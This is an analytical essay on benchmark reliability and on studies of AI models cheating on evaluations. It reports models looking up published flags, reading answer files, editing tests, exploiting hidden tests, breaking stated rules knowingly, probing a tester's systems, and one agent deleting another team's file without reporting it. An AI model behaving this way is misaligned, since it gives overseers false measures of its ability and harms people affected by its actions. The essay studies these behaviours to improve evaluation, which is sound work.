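A model's results on one benchmark strongly predict its results on others, which would not be the case if high scores mostly reflected effort on particular tests.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks, covering fewer than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They summarised these scores with *factors*, hidden quantities that raise or lower many scores together. The first factor, chosen to explain as much of the variation between models as possible, accounted for 90% of it in a complete table of 42 models and four benchmarks, and 78% in one of 11 models and seven benchmarks. Adding a second factor brought the share above 90% in every table they tried. But some of those tables had only six or seven models, and so few models can't differ in many independent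 ways.

Frontier models score highest on the first factor, and small or old models score lowest. Scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it, including those on AIME 2026 and the February 2026 Harvard–MIT tournament. These mathematics contests use new problems each year, so the factor isn't confined to old public questions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also cite Ilić and Gignac, who found that a single factor explained 85% of the variation among 591 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

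The factors are good enough to predict missing scores. From a model's results on five well-chosen benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict its other scores with a median error of about 4 points. For 27 newly released models, the error was just under 5 points when they used only data from before each model's release.

We would expect all this if the tests measured one broad skill, but broad gaming could produce the same pattern. If a developer prepared its models for every popular benchmark, all their scores would rise together, and we couldn't distinguish that from skill using the first factor. Many of the scores also come from the developers' own reports.

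Preparing models equally helps separate the two explanations. If the general factor came mainly from how much models had practised, it should shrink once they have all practised equally. In the study of 61 models, it grew from 70% to 86% of the variation, and from 74% to 93% among the Qwen models alone. Models whose initial training used more computing power also tended to score higher on it. At least among downloadable models, general skill explains these results much better than general gaming does. The same is probably true of the large closed models, but the evidence is less direct because nobody outside the companies that make them has prepared them equally.

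The second factor seems to reflect preparation more, since earlier work has linked it to how much a model trained on the kind of task being tested. It contrasts benchmarks such as the programming tests BigCodeBench and MBPP+ with AIME 2026 and tests of web search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick did better on the first group than their general level would predict. This could be because of gaming on well-known tests, or because developers had begun to train later models in competition mathematics and search.

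### How secure is first place?

Closely matched models can change order between tests even when their scores share a strong general factor. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that one factor explained 95% of the variation in scores on cybersecurity tests. Yet two of these benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, ranked the same ten models quite differently on tasks with the same purpose. The rank correlation (τ) between them was 0.29 for rating how serious a software flaw is and 0.24 for identifying who carried out an attack. They used different rules for reading and scoring answers, which may account for much of the disagreement.

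A simple example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that general skill varies between models with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that each test adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Skill then accounts for 95% of the variance in scores. If two models differ in skill by 20 points, the better one scores higher 99.9% of the time, but if they differ by 2 points, it does so only 62% of the time. The ranking therefore separates strong models from weak ones reliably but often puts neighbours in the wrong order. Similarly, the 4-to-5-point errors in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions hardly matter across the whole field, but they exceed many of the gaps between leaders.

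Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much of the top model's score comes from luck in which questions the test includes. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the models on that sample, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full test. They did this 5,000 times and averaged the excess. Luck has a larger effect on smaller samples, so they multiplied the average by the square root of 268/500. This gave 0.9 points, which lowers the leading score from 79.2% to 78.3%.

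They also used the samples to group entries whose order the test can't settle.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected score | Entries in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 4 |
| LiveBench, coding | 128 | 81 | 86.7% | 85.6% | 2 |
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
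| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| Tau2, telecom support | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |

Short tests seem to overstate scores the most, judging by the row with 50 tasks. Halving the expected overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues found more than one entry in the leading group on 12 of the 14 benchmarks they examined.

To check the correction, they repeatedly split each test in half, picked the leader on one half and scored it on the other. The leader's score on the first half was off from its score on the second by an average of 2.4 points before correction and 0.7 after. Halving the test makes the problem about 1.4 times as large, but the check is a fair small-scale version of a fresh test.

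An overstatement of 0.9 points is tiny compared with the gap between a frontier model and a weak one, but large compared with the usual winning margin. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. In the February 2026 data that Xu and colleagues used, the third entry was 0.4 points behind the two tied leaders, a difference of two tasks that two memorised fixes could have made up. The correction does not account for such gaming, and keeping the questions private would not remove the effect of luck.

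*The Leaderboard Lottery* found that a reported winner is often not the best model. It also calculated that, on its six tasks, a reader would have to keep between 8 and 35 models, depending on the task, to be 95% sure of including the best one.

First place can change with the mix of subjects on a test, as well as by chance in the choice of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) simulated 1,000-question tests with different mixes of subjects and found that a new mix could change which model came out best, even when the overall order stayed roughly the same. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that rankings varied substantially between the subjects of MMLU. In the 2023 contest described in *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025), which was for fine-tuning language models efficiently, the overall winner had the highest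 score in only one of the eight final categories. A few votes can also decide first place. Huang et al. (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, could change the top model on Chatbot Arena by removing 0.003% of the votes. They chose those votes for their effect, so the result shows how fragile first place is, not how often it changes by accident.

A model's score also depends on the program it runs in. The two entries tied for first on SWE-bench Verified both ran Claude 4.5 Opus, but in different programs for finding and editing code. In a third program, the same model scored 76.8% and tied for fifth, although its settings also differed. The order of these entries is therefore little help in choosing a model.

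A score based on one try per question also doesn't show how consistent a model is. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, and each try is independent, it will get only 86% of the questions right five times in a row. Another model might always fail the same 3% of questions and always pass the rest, so it would still get 97% right over any number of tries. The two would tie on a leaderboard based on single tries, but the second is much better for work that has to be right every time.

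## An audit of 22 models on Cybench

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 models' attempts at Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles, to find out how the models earned their points, which retests can't show.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions. Each puzzle hides a secret string, called a *flag*, behind a security flaw that the player has to find and exploit. In one, faulty code on a login page lets a player skip the one-time password. The fastest human team took 2 minutes on the easiest puzzle and nearly 25 hours on the hardest. A program scores each attempt by checking only whether the player found the right string. Players often publish their solutions after a competition, so a model with internet access may be able to look up the answer.

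### Three prompts and four checks

Kouremetis and colleagues work at the security company Dreadnode, whose software ran the tests. They chose Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty puzzles and gave every model the same tools, including web search. Each model attempted each puzzle once under each of three prompts, with a limit of 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

At baseline, the researchers gave no instructions about cheating. In the standard prompt, they told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, without looking up its solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. In the severe prompt, they listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure, even with the right flag. The three conditions produced 1,518 attempts. The researchers dropped 23 of these because Grok 4.20 mostly quit without doing anything under the standard prompt.

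The audit had four stages. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read a transcript of everything the model wrote and did in each attempt. A simple program then searched the transcripts for suspicious patterns, such as a competition's name in a web search. Where the two disagreed, the judge reviewed the disputed action again, and a human reviewer settled any remaining disagreements. The team added the later stages after finding that the judge overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. The average transcript had about 111 messages.

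The audit counted looking up published answers as cheating, along with reading answer files or other parts of the testing system. Models could search for general hacking techniques, but searching for the answer to the puzzle counted as cheating even if the search found nothing.

The *pass rate*, which benchmarks normally report, is the share of puzzles for which the model submitted the right flag. The *solve rate* counts only passes with no sign of cheating. *Cheating propensity* is the share of puzzles on which the model tried to cheat, whether or not it passed. At baseline, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8 puzzles cleanly and 11 with cheating, and it cheated on 4 others that it failed. Its pass rate was therefore 83%, its solve rate 35% and its cheating propensity 65%.

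### How much cheating there was

At baseline, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-0528, which didn't pass a single puzzle.

| Prompt | Average propensity | Clean passes | Cheated passes | Cheated share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 132 | 78 | 37.1% |
| Standard (21 models) | 18.6% | 174 | 30 | 14.7% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 174 | 11 | 5.9% |

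At baseline, 161 of the 167 attempts with cheating used web search. The prompts worked much better against this than against reading the test's files. Under the severe prompt, web-search cheating fell to 25 attempts, while attempts involving the test's files rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that hadn't looked in those files at baseline did so under this prompt.

Judging by what they wrote, some models broke the rule knowingly. Under the severe prompt, Qwen 3.6 Plus declined to read a published solution because of the rule, failed to solve the puzzle by itself, and read the solution about 80 messages later. The judge found seven attempts under that prompt in which a model mentioned the rule and then cheated.

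In a blog post of the same title, Kouremetis (2026) writes that the severe prompt backfired, making four models cheat more. The paper more cautiously describes the small increases as no larger than chance would produce.

### The leaders against the rest

Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between how many puzzles a model solved and how often it cheated. They did not compare the top-ranked models with the others, which is the comparison needed to test for enrichment. The next table is a new calculation from their per-model results.

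The four leaders were Claude Opus 4.6, with 20 baseline passes, and Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with 19 each. The next model had 14. The same four led under the standard prompt. They also led under the severe prompt, except that GLM-5.1 tied the lowest of them.

| Measure | Four leaders | Other 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline passes per model | 19.3 | 7.4 |
| Baseline clean solves per model | 12.3 | 4.6 |
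| Baseline cheated passes per model | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Cheated share of baseline passes | 36% (28 of 77) | 38% (50 of 133) |
| Propensity, baseline | 40.2% | 31.4% |
| Propensity, standard prompt | 17.4% | 18.9% (17 models) |
| Propensity, severe prompt | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Clean solves per model, severe prompt | 16.0 | 6.1 |

At baseline, the four leaders' average propensity to cheat is 8.8 points higher than the other models', about the size of gap that random selection would typically produce. Propensity varies so much between models, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, that four models picked at random would typically differ from the rest by about 9 points. The gap also depends on Opus 4.8. Without it, the leaders' average is 31.9%, practically the same as the other models'.

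When the researchers forbade cheating in the strongest terms, the leaders attempted it about a third as often as the other models did. Grok 4.20 made a quarter of the other models' attempts, but the leaders' rate is still lower when Grok 4.20 is excluded.

The share of passes that were cheated was almost the same for the leaders as for the other models, but the leaders had more passes of both kinds. Their lead at baseline was nearly 12 puzzles. If every cheated pass would otherwise have been a failure, about 4 of those 12 came from gaming, and the leaders clearly gained more from gaming than the other models did.

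The severe prompt gives a rough check on that assumption, because the models faced the same puzzles and cheated far less. Counting only clean solves, the leaders were still 9.9 puzzles ahead. Gaming therefore probably explains no more than about 2 puzzles of the 12-puzzle lead, and some of that drop would be the winner's curse, since the four leaders were chosen by their scores on a single run.

### What a cheated pass hides

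The results for Opus 4.8 show why the two estimates differ. At baseline it was joint second by passes but eighth by clean solves, behind GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A buyer who discarded its cheated passes would have taken it for a middling model that looked up its answers. Under the standard prompt, it solved 20 puzzles cleanly, the most of any model under any prompt.

Opus 4.8 left only three puzzles unsolved that time, so it must have solved at least 8 of the 11 that it had passed by cheating. Two of the three had no clean solves from any other model either. Luck can't explain an improvement of 12 puzzles. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance can change a model's score by about 4 of the 23 puzzles between runs, based on how often results changed between prompts when the model hadn't cheated. Under the severe prompt, Opus 4.8 fell to 14 clean solves, a slightly larger drop than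 luck would usually produce, and the paper doesn't explain it.

GPT-5.4 is similar. The paper presents it as the worst case of inflation because only 2 of its 10 baseline passes were clean, but it solved 9 puzzles cleanly when told not to cheat.

This was common. Excluding Grok 4.20, the models passed 205 puzzles at baseline and 204 under the standard prompt, but cheated passes fell from 75 to 30 and clean passes rose from 130 to 174. The same models' clean results under the stricter prompts suggest that cheating added about 7 points to the average score. Kouremetis and colleagues put this inflation at about 15 points, the whole gap between the average pass rate of 41.5% and the average solve rate of 26.1%. That overstates the effect, because a model that took a shortcut might have passed without it.

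Throwing out the cheated passes didn't make the ranking a better guide to what models could do honestly. Baseline passes, including the cheated ones, had a correlation of 0.93 with clean solves under the severe prompt, compared with 0.86 for baseline clean solves. With 22 models, that difference may be due to chance.

Some of the shortcuts did raise scores. Five of the puzzles had no clean solves at baseline, yet models passed them 40 times, more than half of all the cheated passes. Models passed three of these puzzles 20 times in total at baseline, but solved them cleanly only once under the two stricter prompts combined.

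Weaker models may also depend more on shortcuts. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) told GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rely only on their own reasoning on an older set of 180 puzzles, and the share the models solved fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. But the instruction also ruled out any knowledge from their training, which may have kept them from using ordinary security knowledge.

### How far to trust the comparison

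Three of the four leaders come from Anthropic, so they are hardly four independent cases. Anthropic's six models had the highest average propensity of any developer's at baseline, 44.2%. Its three leaders averaged 46% and its other three models 42%. GPT-5.5, the remaining leader, had a propensity of 21.7%, the same as the much weaker GPT-5.4 Mini and far below GPT-5.4's 56.5%. So the leaders' higher figure may reflect their developer more than their rank.

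The baseline also had no rule against searching the web. Looking up an answer still counts as gaming, and as NIST points out, models that keep to the spirit of a task are at a disadvantage in the comparison. But a security worker faced with a known flaw would rightly look it up too, so baseline propensity partly measures how readily a model searches. The figures under the severe prompt are a better measure of obedience, and they favour the leaders.

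The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is a weaker part of the audit. It was one of the 22 models, and it audited five others from its own developer. The researchers inspected several hundred transcripts by hand but never measured the judge's accuracy separately in this setting. If the judge and the pattern-matching program both missed something, the transcript would normally have been recorded as clean. But a web search leaves a plain record in the transcript, so a model couldn't easily have hidden one.

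A model that recalls a solution from training leaves no such record. The puzzles date from 2022 to 2024, so newer models may have been trained on published solutions. Lee and colleagues found that models and agents that solved 14.4% of the old puzzles solved only 6.3% of those in live competitions, although the live puzzles may also have been harder.

Results on other tests suggest that the leaders' skill is real. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a different set of 285 hard puzzles, Opus 4.8 solved 48.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 8 baseline passes on Cybench. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat and that AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. AISI's *How Far Behind the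 Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of the three Opus models that led on Cybench.

### Why earlier audits found so little

Earlier audits of Cybench made cheating look rare. Hamin and Edelman reported successful cheating in at least 0.3% of CAISI's attempts, which NIST traces to three cases from GPT-5 and one from o3. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the Meerkat study (Stein, Brown and others, April 2026) found cheating in 16 of 464 successful attempts, or 3.4%.

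Kouremetis and colleagues say their rates are higher because they counted more kinds of behaviour, included failed attempts, and used a baseline with no rule against cheating. Failed attempts can't explain much of the gap, because it remains when only cheated passes are counted. Those passes made up 15% of all their baseline attempts, about 50 times CAISI's figure, and 37% of their baseline passes, about 11 times Meerkat's.

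A missing rule doesn't separate them from CAISI either, since CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its own Cybench prompts had not told models to avoid looking up flags or solutions. CAISI's definition was also broader in one way, because it counted guessing the flag as attempted cheating, while Kouremetis and colleagues didn't count guesses. All 14 models in CAISI's analysis guessed at least once, but none guessed correctly.

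The auditors set a lower bar than CAISI for calling a pass cheated. They counted a pass if the model had searched for the answer, even if it found nothing and then solved the puzzle by itself. CAISI counted a case only if the cheating had led to the solution. As CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains, three AI reviewers compared each transcript with the intended solution, and CAISI kept the cases where their average confidence was at least 5 out of 10. People then checked each reported success.

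The tools probably made a bigger difference. CAISI's agents found solutions online by writing their own code, while Kouremetis and colleagues supplied a ready-made search tool. When Lee and colleagues added web search to an existing agent, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. They found 71 cheating attempts in the logs, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag. Their agent began every puzzle with a web search, so the experiment is better evidence of what web access makes possible than of how often a model would choose to use it.

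In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) used the original version of that agent, without the added search tool. They tested six models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on Cybench and three similar sets of puzzles. Of the 1,056 flags the models recovered, only 17 came from memory or a lookup. The six included the two leaders that cheated on 20 of their 46 baseline attempts in the Dreadnode study, so the low rate can't be explained by the models being older or less prone to cheating. That could still partly explain CAISI's figure, since CAISI audited no models newer than GPT-5.

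Even with the search tool removed, Milner and colleagues found neither a real attack nor a valid chain of reasoning behind 31% of the Cybench flags. Across the four sets, this was usually because the flag was exposed somewhere in the puzzle's environment, which is often a fault in the puzzle. Human reviewers also disagreed with about 13% of the verdicts that a model had not demonstrated an attack.

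When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by a visible attack, all six models' scores fell by similar amounts. Differences between models explained almost none of the variation, and differences between puzzle sets explained more. When gaming is spread this evenly, choosing the top-ranked model doesn't select for it. On Cybench, the rankings before and after the correction correlated at 0.88. On the puzzles from Hack The Box, a training site for hackers, the correlation was −0.06, but all six models were strong and recovered most of the flags, so a few disputed flags were enough to scramble the order.

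## Do more capable models cheat more?

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had run in its standard setup. In December, the security company Gray Swan published tests of 20 models, in which OpenAI's newer and stronger GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least. These results are only weak evidence that models cheat less as they improve, because the two tests were different and other comparisons don't show the same pattern.

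Choosing by top rank selects for gaming unless skilled models game sufficiently less than weak ones. In the Cybench audit, the leaders didn't clearly cheat more than the rest, but the audit covered only one set of puzzles. A cheating rate is also only a rough guide to how much gaming adds to a score, because failed attempts add no points.

### One model, three time horizons

METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. METR runs the model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of the form

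P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. With β = 1, the model would succeed on a third of tasks twice that long.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts.

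| An attempt with cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |
| nothing (METR drops it) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

An extreme case shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model honestly completes every task of up to 8 hours and cheats on every longer one. If cheating counts as failure, its time horizon is a little over 8 hours. If cheating counts as success, its success rate never drops to 50%, so its time horizon has no limit. If METR drops the cheated attempts, no tasks over 8 hours remain, so the data can't show where the success rate would fall to 50%. Dropping GPT-5.6 Sol's cheated attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

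METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its usual rule may understate skill, since a model that cheated might have solved the task without cheating, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on many Cybench puzzles. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR thought Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

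The first two estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, so Sol's place in a ranking by time horizon would depend mostly on which counting rule was used.

### The newest leaders

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Agents are models that use software tools to work through a task by themselves. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

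| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests and ranks models, put Claude Fable 5.2 first for overall ability in November 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Both are among the seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. Anyone who chose either model for its rank would have got one that cheats far less than most of the field on tasks like those in the tests.

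The order among the lowest rates is uncertain. Gray Swan's interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so Astra and Fable may not differ much. An error of that size could not explain the gap between these models and Grok 4.7.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest cheating rates. The result may therefore come from how those two companies train their models, and may not hold for capable models in general. Among models from the same company, Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But these comparisons don't separate capability from training, because a newer model is usually both more capable and trained differently.

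### Visible and hidden tests

Some researchers measure gaming by holding back part of the test. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query. The specification already called for such combinations, so the hidden tests added no new requirements.

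Zhao and colleagues define the *reward hacking gap* as the share of visible tests a model passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes. They found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps, and concluded that less capable models tend to hack more.

But every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap between its visible and hidden scores is roughly 100% minus the hidden score. A model that passes 80% of the hidden tests has a gap of about 20 points, whether or not it tried to cheat. The trend mainly shows that stronger models write better software.

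The programs themselves support that reading. Deliberate exploits were rare, and more often the agent had built features that worked separately but failed in combination. In one deliberate exploit, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler instead ran the visible test programs through an existing one and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

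The most inflated scores came from the largest programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The strongest models in SpecBench had the least inflated scores, but the visible scores were nearly equal, so someone choosing a model couldn't use them to tell which models were strongest.

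Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, looked for more explicit cheating. They gave agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also held the test cases and the program that ran the tests. An agent could copy the expected answers into its solution or edit the tests. Nine of the problems had faulty tests that an honest solution could easily fail, for example because they accepted only one of several correct answers.

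Gabor and colleagues used hidden tests, a check for edited test files and AI judges to look for cheating by three commercial coding agents, then reviewed the flagged cases by hand.

| Agent and model | Copied in test answers, 145 sound problems | Copied in test answers, 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 0.7% | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2 of 9 |

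Gemini also altered the test program on one of the sound problems, although its solution was correct. Claude did something less blatant on 20.7% of the sound problems, where it wrote a rough rule that worked for many of the test cases but didn't solve the problem in general. Gabor and colleagues classed this as misaligned behaviour, not reward hacking. If they had counted it as reward hacking, Claude would have looked far worse than the other models.

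They then ran ten models in the same setup, with GPT-5 as the judge. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, cheating fell as accuracy rose, on both sound and faulty problems. The early Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out for cheating on sound problems, but o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more than it did on faulty ones. Across all developers, cheating showed no significant trend over time. The rates for faulty problems are coarse because there were only nine such problems, so one more case of cheating raises a model's rate by 11 percentage points.

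### Shortcuts beside an honest route

A model has few ways to pass a faulty test without cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested models on tasks they could finish honestly, including cleaning data, searching logs and making programs faster. In one task, the model has to find certain entries in a 50 MB log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them, finishing in two steps.

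Fixed rules flagged such shortcuts using a record of every command a model ran and every file it read or wrote. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with 47, then checked 50 unflagged runs and found no missed cases. The tasks also had harder variants, with more data or tighter limits but the same loopholes.

| Model | Success | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
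| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Thaman tested 13 models. The four with the highest success rates (the first four in the table) had an average exploit rate of 4.7% on the standard tasks, nearly the same as the 4.5% average for the other nine. The correlation between success and exploits across all 13 is 0.26, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. It rises to 0.61 without the two Claude 4.5 models, so whether capable models seem to cheat more in this sample depends on whether it includes one developer's latest models.

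A run could count as both a success and an exploit, so cheating might have raised some of these success rates, though it probably had little effect on the average. When Thaman closed the loopholes, exploits fell by 88%, but average success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. As on Cybench, many models that took a shortcut could apparently have succeeded without it.

### Different loopholes attract different models

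Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) removed most of the doubt about detecting cheating by planting the loopholes themselves. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, they gave models text games to play and access to a simulated file system. In single-player games, the files contained either the solution or source code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. A program recorded each use of a planted loophole, so no judge had to interpret the model's behaviour.

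They ran 12 models on 21 games. Each trial was three games in a row and counted as hacked if the model used a planted loophole in any of them. They also calculated how often each model won the games where it didn't hack, as a rough measure of skill.

| Model | Wins without hacking | Read solution | Exploited bug | Read opponent's instructions | Inserted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
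| GLM-5.1 | 56.9% | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| o3 | 56.0% | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8% | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3% | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.7% | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.6% | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% |

How often a model exploits one loophole barely predicts how often it exploits another. Across the 12 models, the rate of reading solutions has a correlation of 0.01 with the rate of exploiting bugs and 0.18 with the rate of reading the opponent's instructions. The correlation between exploiting bugs and reading instructions is −0.29. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs the least and inserted text into its opponent's view by far the most. If a benchmark had only one kind of loophole, the models that cheated most on it would therefore depend on which kind it was.

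Skill doesn't predict the average rate either. The four models that won most without hacking used a loophole in 17.9% of trials on average, compared with 16.9% for the other eight. The correlation is 0.33, but it drops to 0.08 without Gemma 4, the weakest player. The measure of skill leaves out the games in which a model hacked. If models tended to hack when they were losing, the measure overstates the skill of those that hack most.

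### Rules against cheating, and nothing to steal

The UK AI Security Institute looked for a trend in cheating among leading models on security tasks. It used an AI monitor to flag actions in each run that were outside the task or against its rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports the rates from 475 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
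|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear trend in cheating with capability. If the runs are independent, each rate has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the differences among OpenAI's three models could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's models attempted to cheat in 12.7% of their runs and Anthropic's in 8.4%. That difference is harder to attribute to chance, although repeated runs of the same tasks provide less evidence than independent runs would. GPT-5.6 Sol, the worst public model in METR's standard setup, did not stand out in AISI's tests.

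AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

Models also look for answers that have been removed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent models 20 difficult changes to make to the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui blocked internet access, removed all later versions of the code from the project's history and ran each model three times per task. In some runs, a model began honestly, got stuck and searched the history for the official fix. When that failed, it might search the raw storage behind the history, and finally the rest of the computer.

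Nearly every model tried something like this, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui doesn't rank the models, and the definition of cheating is broad. Its most serious category includes listing the installed libraries, because the model might be looking for a newer copy of the code, but an honest programmer might also list them to see what is available. The searches didn't raise the models' scores, because there was no fix to find.

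### Why the rates don't add up

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) calls the evidence on whether more capable models cheat more mixed. According to Rogero, the coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark whose tests no honest solution can pass, gave the same general result, except for Claude models.

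The rates measure different things, so putting them all in one chart would be misleading. Thaman counts single runs, while Roth and colleagues count three games as one trial. A model that hacked in 10% of games, independently, would score 27% by their measure (1 − 0.9³). Gray Swan's definition covers a careless deletion, METR's covers exploits and forbidden strategies, and SpecBench's gap includes ordinary bugs.

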